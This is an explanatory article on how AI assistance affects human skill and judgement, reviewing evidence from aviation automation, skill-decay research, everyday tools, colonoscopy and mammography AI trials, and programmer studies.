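# Human judgement and skill retention as AI takes over tasks

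## What does it mean to keep or lose a skill when a machine does the task?

Skill retention, or keeping a learned ability over time, depends heavily on use. People who stop doing a task tend to get slower and less accurate at it, and people who never do it do not learn it. The issue is an old one in aviation, where autopilots took over much of the flying decades ago. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought it to offices, hospitals and schools. AI systems now write software, draft reports and mark suspicious areas on medical images, work through which people used to learn their trades and stay in practice. Researchers in medicine, education, psychology and economics study how this change affects human ability, and whether people who do less of the work can still tell when a machine has done it badly.

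### Skill and judgement

A skill is an ability, built through practice, to do a task well without the machine. Judgement is the ability to decide what matters in a case, what to aim for, and whether to rely on an answer.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Noticing a flat, pale polyp half hidden behind a fold is a skill. Software can now do much of the noticing by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Deciding whether the box surrounds a polyp or only a bubble takes judgement, and so does deciding whether to remove a polyp. If the patient is 84, takes a blood thinner and has a weak heart, removing it could cause bleeding within the week, while leaving it could lead to cancer in ten years, and the patient may not live that long.

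Skill and judgement are hard to separate in practice. A doctor who has examined several thousand bowels unaided can compare the software's box with that experience, while a doctor who has always worked with the software must take the box largely on trust. Losing a skill can therefore damage judgement even where the machine performs the skill very well. The definition of judgement also allows for AI systems, which recommend treatments and rank options, and how well they do this has to be measured.

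### Performance with the machine and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. Unassisted performance, the usual test of skill, is how well the same person does it once the AI is removed.

How well someone performs with a machine doesn't show how well they would perform without it. In an invented example, two trainees using the same detection software each find 90 polyps out of 100. With the software off, one finds 80 and the other 55. If the manufacturer then improves the software, both assisted scores could rise to 95 without either trainee having learned anything. Assisted performance can therefore rise while skill rises, falls or stays the same. All three occur in practice. Aysa Fan (2026) reviewed the experiments in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and found that AI reliably improved assisted work, while its effects on later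 unassisted ability ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive.

Psychologists made this distinction long before AI, as one between performance and learning. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice, while learning is the change that lasts after a delay and under different conditions. A fair test of skill therefore takes away the tool, comes after a delay, and uses a problem the person has not seen before. A quicker test is to ask the person to explain their work. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a second-year medical resident whose AI-generated patient note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

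Unassisted performance matters when the AI is unavailable, when its output is wrong, and when colleagues dispute that output, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026). The last two situations are more important for most professions, because an outage is obvious and an error may not be. How much they matter depends on the task. Few people miss being able to extract square roots by hand, and an uncaught spelling mistake does little harm, but a missed tumour may be fatal.

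### Three ways to end up without a skill

Much of this literature now uses vocabulary that came from medicine. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) distinguishes three ways that handing clinical work to AI can leave doctors less able.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Berzin and Topol give the example of an observational study in which experienced colonoscopists seemed to become somewhat worse at detecting polyps without AI after routinely working with it.

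Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The physician Samir Grover describes how this could happen in endoscopy, which includes colonoscopy. A trainee who starts with detection software on rarely searches the screen alone, has less reason to develop a systematic search pattern, and takes cues from the system about whether the inspection has been thorough enough. Grover calls this a risk and says there are not yet definitive data comparing such trainees with earlier ones.

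Mis-skilling means learning a skill wrongly by absorbing a machine's errors. It is dangerous because it looks like ordinary learning to the person doing it. Tsim and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. Their diagnoses were less accurate than those of students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. The error counts as mis-skilling in the full sense only if it lasts beyond the session, so that the student applies the same wrong rule to the next patient without AI.

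Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling because an employer can test the same person before and after they start using AI. With never-skilling there is no earlier score, so researchers have to compare groups of newcomers who trained differently, and comparison groups become scarce once everybody trains with AI. In their review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, Natali and colleagues (2025) also distinguish the erosion of expertise from the shrinking of opportunities to acquire it, which they call "upskilling inhibition".

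### Why practice builds skill, and what offloading removes

Practice works partly through retrieval. Each time a person recalls an answer from memory instead of reading it, the answer becomes easier to recall again. Practice also works through error correction, in which the learner commits to an answer, finds out it was wrong, and works out why. Both processes feel like a struggle. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder and the resulting learning more durable. Fan argues that if people build skill through the effortful parts of a task, an AI assistant that takes over those parts by default removes the learning along with the inconvenience.

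Cognitive offloading means handing part of one's thinking or remembering to an outside aid, as people do harmlessly with a shopping list. Greengrass writes that doctors making a diagnosis may offload recalling information, detecting a sign, synthesising the evidence or ranking possible causes. Over years of telling similar cases apart, doctors build what medical educators call illness scripts, which are mental summaries of how a disease typically appears. If the AI always tells the cases apart for them, they may never form a script for an unfamiliar disease. Greengrass expects this risk to be concentrated in ambiguous cases, because doctors are most likely to want help with those.

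Greengrass also describes a deeper form, metacognitive offloading, in which the doctor also relies on the system to check whether the reasoning is adequate. (Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking.) This borders on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias concerns the current decision, whereas repeated offloading may change what the person can do later.

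Not all effort is valuable. Retyping a patient's address into a second form teaches nothing, and Greengrass would let machines do it. A beginner can also find the work too difficult. In one trial that Fan reviews, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students who got direct advice. It is hard to tell in advance which effort is useful. Greengrass counts sorting information and coping with interruptions among the skills a clinician needs to keep, though both seem like pure burden.

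### Skill already formed and skill still forming

Much of the disagreement about AI and skills comes from people looking at different populations. An experienced lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract draws on skill built over years, while a law student doing the same is supposed to be still building that skill. Fan calls the lawyer's position the stock state and the student's the formation state. The terms describe a person in relation to a field at a given time, so a senior programmer who takes up an unfamiliar code library is back in the formation state for that library.

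Fan then separates the quantities that a researcher might measure. One is the immediate output, written Y: the contract, the essay, the code. Another is unassisted capability, which Fan writes as K₀ before a period of AI use and K₁ after it. The change in skill is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Two further variables describe how the person used the AI. Z is how the system offers help, such as by giving answers or hints or by commenting on the person's own attempt. A is the share of the thinking that the person does. Z influences A but does not determine it, since one student may click through hints passively while another checks every line of a finished answer. Experimenters can randomly assign Z but not A, so nobody has yet established Fan's favoured explanation, that skill depends on who does the thinking, though it remains a strong candidate.

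The largest body of evidence on AI use consists of logs, which record Y and the wording of the request. The Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI developer Anthropic built from more than four million conversations with its assistant, classed about 57% of use as augmentation, meaning that the person and the AI worked on something together, and about 43% as automation. No log includes a test with the AI switched off, before or after, so ΔK is missing and the 57% is not evidence that people keep their skills. The users are also mostly skilled workers, who are in the stock state. The labels are ambiguous too. Anthropic classed about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further exchange. Some of those students presumably copied the answer and others studied it, but the logs look the same in both cases.

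Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. The study is observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

Fan claims only that existing measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding the formation of skill across a population, which undermines both alarm and reassurance. Although Fan does not extend the argument this far, it also applies to deskilling, because logs do not reveal that either. An accountant whose unaided ability is declining may send the same requests, and get the same good results, as one whose ability is intact.

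### How much AI can do, and how many people use it

How much this matters in practice depends on how much work AI can take over. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that public models' abilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

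METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. The right human comparison is therefore a new hire or freelancer who lacks that background. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

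Models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement, though they are improving at these too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers mark the designs. According to Newsroom America, recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are probably weaker at judgement partly because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when success is vague or slow to appear.

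Many US employees use AI at work, but few use it daily. In August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking survey found that 53% used it in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but 17% or less in seven of the ten industries. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits were even more concentrated. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved, and savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Senior people mostly learned their work before these tools existed, so their good experience with AI is weak evidence about how the same tools affect a newcomer who has yet to learn those skills.

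Workers' own impressions will not settle whether they have kept a skill. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, and that most notice no change in mental effort. But people are poor judges of their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

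### Beyond the individual

Fan argues that when earlier technologies displaced workers, society recovered mainly through education, as the next generation learned whatever the new economy needed, usually the more demanding work that machines could not do. That recovery depended on the learning process staying intact, but students now hand over the demanding work to AI too. In Anthropic's student data, students delegated creating and analysing more than other kinds of thinking.

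A society that relies on AI also needs people who can check it. Human oversight is a person's duty and power to check, correct or stop what an AI system does, but someone who cannot recognise a mistake can make little use of that power. Other people steer AI systems, which means deciding what the systems are built to do, how they behave and where they are used. Control over steering may be concentrated in a few organisations, or it may spread more widely through public participation and open-weight models. In public participation, people outside the developing firms vote, deliberate, rate outputs or bargain. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run and change them.

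Skill affects how much control people have over a machine, even in routine decisions such as how sensitive to make the polyp detector. That setting determines how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer. A hospital can challenge the manufacturer's setting if its doctors still know what an unaided examination finds; otherwise it will probably have to accept the default.

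## What did earlier automation do to human skill?

Like aviation, the chemical industry automated early. By the early 1980s, computers ran chemical plants minute by minute, and the people who had controlled the plants by hand stayed on to supervise.

### The operator's remaining work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must still step in on the rare occasions when the process goes wrong, but the machine now does the routine control that used to prepare the operator for this work.

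Bainbridge described several abilities that operators lose when they stop controlling a process by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may do the same. Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, because they build it only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Finally, they need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm has to act without that knowledge.

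Supervision is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

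Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were then "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Today this would be called deskilling in one generation followed by never-skilling in the next. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge argued from existing studies of operators and pilots and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

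### Deskilling as a way to control work

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual. Skill gave these workers status and some say over their work.

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had worked as a coppersmith, put that conflict at the centre of *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers assign the planning of work to managers and engineers, and leave workers to carry out simplified steps that take little training. This makes labour cheaper and easier to replace. It also gives employers control, because workers who no longer understand the whole job cannot easily set its pace. One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool. A machinist used to read the drawing and choose the cuts, but with the new tools a programmer in an office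 could make those choices in advance.

Braverman was writing about deskilled jobs. A machinist in such a job may keep the skill for years, but the employer no longer needs to hire anyone who has it.

The main reply to Braverman from other scholars of work was that employers have more than one strategy. Andrew Friedman argued in 1977 that managers often give skilled workers "responsible autonomy" because they depend on those workers' initiative and goodwill. Other critics pointed out that technology also creates skilled jobs, such as programming and maintenance, so the decline of a craft does not show that skill has fallen across the economy. Some firms taught their machinists to program the new tools. These are strong objections to deskilling as a general law, but it could still happen in the way Braverman described. A machine's effect on skill depends partly on how managers divide the work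 around it.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In the best-known cockpit test of Bainbridge's concern, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The seven captains and nine first officers had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) with varying amounts of automation. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine orders but gave no advice.

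The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. All 16 had originally trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. Only two still practised this, even occasionally, but the pilots almost always stayed on course. Their control was worst in the hurried missed approach. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

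The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which steers the plane along its route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

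The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't pursue it. With a faulty altimeter, only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

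Casner and colleagues explain the difference partly by how people learn these skills. The pilots had practised scanning instruments and moving the controls until they could do both without thinking, and skills learned that well are hard to forget. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same pattern in newly trained pilots who stopped flying for four months. Cognitive skills need more frequent practice, which pilots can get by following along while the computer navigates, but many apparently did not. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. While the computer navigated, 20% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% when it was unavailable. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

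That correlation could also arise because easily distracted pilots navigate worse in any cockpit. The study also had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so the loss is inferred from their early training. Some of the faults may just have been hard to handle, since pilots who reported practising such problems did no better. Still, the pilots had neglected both kinds of skill and retained one much better than the other.

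### Which skills fade fastest

Research on how trained skills decay without use points in a similar direction. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles in a meta-analysis, which combines the findings of many studies. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

d = (later score − score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

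A negative d means people got worse. They had lost almost no skill within a day of training, but after more than a year d reached about −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at that point does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training.

People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and far more at tasks scored on accuracy than at tasks scored on speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Someone returning to a task after a long break may therefore work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes, which a supervisor could easily miss.

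Arthur and colleagues found that skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking a target or solving a problem, faded more than skill at fixed sequences, such as preflight checks (−1.04 against −0.71), the opposite of what they had predicted. This complicates the comparison with pilots, because hand-flying is a continuous task and pilots' hand-flying skill lasted well in the simulator. How thoroughly people first learned a skill may explain the difference, but few of the pooled studies reported it.

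There is also little evidence on the long gaps that matter most at work. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results, half of which covered breaks of a week or less, and only three results covered more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) used a much larger set of 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Losses varied widely around these averages. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first-aid and life-support test two years after certification. In contrast, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 35 papers relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss (−0.38), with no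 clear linear relationship to the time since last use.

People in studies of skill decay stop doing the task altogether, whereas people who supervise a machine still see the work and sometimes do it. The published rates of skill loss are therefore probably closer to a worst case for an attentive supervisor, though they may be about right for one who has stopped paying attention.

### Satnavs, calculators and search engines

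The evidence on everyday tools is more mixed. Satellite navigation (GPS) seems a likely cause of deskilling, because it removes the need to notice landmarks and build a mental map. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young drivers in virtual mazes. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use relied less on spatial memory, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. However, the correlations were only about −0.2, or about 4% of the variation between people. Thirteen drivers came back three years later, and those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined more on some measures.

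Dahmani and Bohbot argue that a poor sense of direction does not lead people to use GPS more, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. This evidence is weak, since these ratings poorly predicted how well people did in the study's mazes.

Larger collections of evidence suggest that GPS use has a small and inconsistent effect on navigation skill. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found that GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of an environment (−0.18) and a poorer sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear link with the ability to find a route. It rated 69% of the studies it reviewed as having a moderate to high risk of bias. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no association between relying on GPS and navigating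 badly.

Calculators caused similar worries, but the results were reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which covered 79 and 54 classroom studies. In both, calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving more than they harmed them. However, Ellington found clear gains only when pupils could also use calculators in the test, so these were gains in assisted performance. Without calculators the results were mixed, though she found no harm. Hembree and Dessart did find signs of harm to basic skills in fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten, but in no other year group. Teachers in these studies also still taught arithmetic.

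The "Google effect" is the idea that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. Sparrow and colleagues reported it in 2011, and it became a standard example of cognitive offloading. Parts of the work have since repeatedly failed to replicate, including in a large project that retested prominent social-science experiments, and Margondai and colleagues decline to treat it as evidence. People may still remember less of what they look up, but the 2011 study is weak evidence for this.

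The largest body of data is on ageing. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment, and their rate of decline was about 26% lower. The "digital dementia" hypothesis, that a lifetime of technology use harms cognition, would predict the opposite.

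The association does not show that technology protects the brain. People in the early stages of dementia may give up their computers, and healthier or richer people may be more likely to own one. The association held up after adjustment for such factors, but the studies differed in what they adjusted for. According to Benge and Scullin's (2026) summary for policymakers, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, 22 studies controlled for health and 15 for socio-economic status. The people studied also adopted digital technology as adults, after finishing their education. And a test for dementia would not detect the loss of a particular skill, since someone can forget how to do long division or read a map and remain mentally healthy into old age.

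### Does generative AI break the pattern?

Some people expect generative AI to damage skill more than earlier tools did, because those tools took over storage and calculation but left people to work out what to say and how to reason. A pupil with a calculator, for example, still decides what to multiply. Generative AI can choose the method, carry it out and write up the answer, and it adapts to each request. If skill grows through composing and reasoning, the mostly reassuring findings about earlier tools may not apply to generative AI. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

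Earlier machines also took over some reasoning, so the contrast with AI is partly overstated. The flight management computer calculates when to turn, and the cockpit warning system identifies faults and recommends remedies. Casner's pilots struggled in these same areas. On that evidence, generative AI could extend a pattern already visible in aviation to far more kinds of work. That breadth may be new. A pilot who relies on a navigation computer still plans and argues unaided outside the cockpit, but someone who uses a chatbot for work, study and personal letters may have few chances left to practise.

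Direct evidence is scarce. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, 83% of people who had just written an essay with a language model could not accurately quote from it. The study had 54 participants, and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the early studies do not establish a lasting decline once people stop using AI. The paper presents a mathematical model of how AI might affect reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge. In the model, if AI sufficiently reduces how much reasoning adds to knowledge, the stable state in which a person keeps both can disappear. Under other assumptions AI improves both, so the model cannot show which will happen.

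A convincing test would randomly assign people to an AI that only looks things up, an AI that also composes and reasons, or no AI, then have everyone work on new problems without help months later. The argument would gain support if the people whose AI had composed for them did clearly worse than the others, and more so if the loss spread to tasks they had never given to AI or persisted after a short refresher. It would lose support if both AI groups did equally well, or if any loss was no larger than ordinary skill decay and disappeared with a little practice. The test would have to measure accuracy as well as speed, and run long enough to detect slow losses, because a month without practice may be too short to reveal one that takes half a year to become large.

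## Do experienced professionals get worse once they work with AI?

Medicine comes closest to this kind of test because hospitals routinely record what doctors find. Large trials in medicine have also measured how much AI helps while doctors are using it, and they help explain why hospitals adopt the software despite worries that doctors will lose skill.

### What AI adds while it is switched on

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most then went to only one radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's published analyses. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading.

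The last analysis, published in January 2026, counted the cancers found between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. The trial did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards. Saving labour also gives radiologists less practice, since the second radiologist no longer sees most of the low-risk images.

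Researchers have run many more trials of colonoscopy software. Their usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they didn't. For advanced growths, which are closer to becoming cancer, the gain was much smaller (12.7% against 11.5%).

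Good doctors may gain less from AI software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, did not show a higher detection rate with the software. Doctors did find more adenomas in total, but the extra ones were mostly tiny. In a three-month trial at Stanford, Zhou's own hospital, Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found no benefit. The detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. Margondai and colleagues describe this trial as randomised, but Zhou calls it retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised trials. However, Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a much larger study, covering 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, found gains regardless of the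 doctor's skill.

The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against the software. Its draft guideline had favoured using the software, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, but the association changed the wording after heavy public comment. The trials measured how many adenomas doctors found, and nobody has yet shown that finding the additional ones prevents cancers or deaths.

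### The Polish colonoscopy study

Berzin and Topol's example of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a larger trial, which switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place so that doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

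In unaided examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the software arrived and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a very large one. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

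In a before-and-after comparison, any other change during the same period can look like an effect of AI, and a good deal else changed in this study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger and more often male than those in the first. For more than a third of all the patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

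Budzyń and colleagues reply that the increases in the share of men and in the use of sedation should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas and sedation tends to improve detection. But younger patients have fewer adenomas, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Zhou thinks some unrecorded differences probably remain.

In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the software made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. If so, some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their unaided groups were also using it on other days and had got worse. A simpler possibility is that patients in the later months had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower detection rates in that period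 both with and without AI. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another objection concerns withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Doctors who look for longer tend to find more. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which they list as a limitation. The centres had become much busier, so doctors could have hurried and found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. It is also possible that they hurried because the software had made them less careful.

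Critics also cite the study's secondary outcomes, but these are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. Margondai and colleagues write that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths declined significantly, and that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Adenomas per colonoscopy did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, though the change just missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). That is a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas held steady, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are larger and easier to see, so a less attentive doctor would probably still notice them. Their steady detection is some reassurance for patients, but it fits either explanation of the fall in the overall detection rate.

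Nineteen doctors is also a small group. The gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News that with fewer than 100 procedures per doctor, his own rate might vary by eight percentage points or more by chance. Pooling the doctors' results reduces that problem, but a few doctors can still strongly affect the overall rate. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for more than half of the overall fall. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

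Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, and UCSF CODEX concludes in a commentary that top performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean. A group with an unusually high score in one period tends to score closer to average in the next, regardless of what happens in between.

Budzyń and Romańczyk at first told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious by December 2025, when the journal printed several letters about the study. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and the other letter writers, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori called the work hypothesis-generating and said the field still had to find out whether the effect was real. They did not address the differences between patients or the missing withdrawal times.

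### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice may not be the reason. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. Three months of reduced practice is very little for someone with decades of experience. Pilots who had barely practised hand-flying for years still did it fairly well.

A drop in attention fits the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and focused when they decide alone. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor may regain attention quickly but would need retraining to regain a lost skill.

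In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues offer a third interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot be used to test this idea because the researchers did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

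### Have other studies found the same fall?

The nearest thing to a replication comes from Norway, and Mori worked on that study too. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six did worse after AI than before it, and three did better.

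In Norway, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The two studies used different measures, but the intervals overlap, so both results are compatible with a modest decline. The Norwegian result makes a decline as large as the Polish estimate look unlikely, at least after AI is removed.

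Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI when researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss may therefore be temporary. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians hardly used the software's help, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it. The software did not improve their detection even while it was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

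*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, studied doctors who were still alternating between working with and without AI. It followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to get better for other reasons, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that the study team included developers of the software.

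Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI but only 16 in the equally large group with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small, and that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed software to see them. The team thinks the patients more likely differed in some unmeasured way. If Henry and East are right, AI would be making examinations worse while doctors use it, which is a separate problem from how well they work without it.

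Neither later study found the decline that the Polish researchers reported, and neither used random assignment to test for it. The Polish result justifies further research, but it does not establish that experienced doctors lose skill.

### Experienced programmers: speed, self-knowledge and dependence

Research on experienced programmers has mostly measured how fast they work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers work on real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

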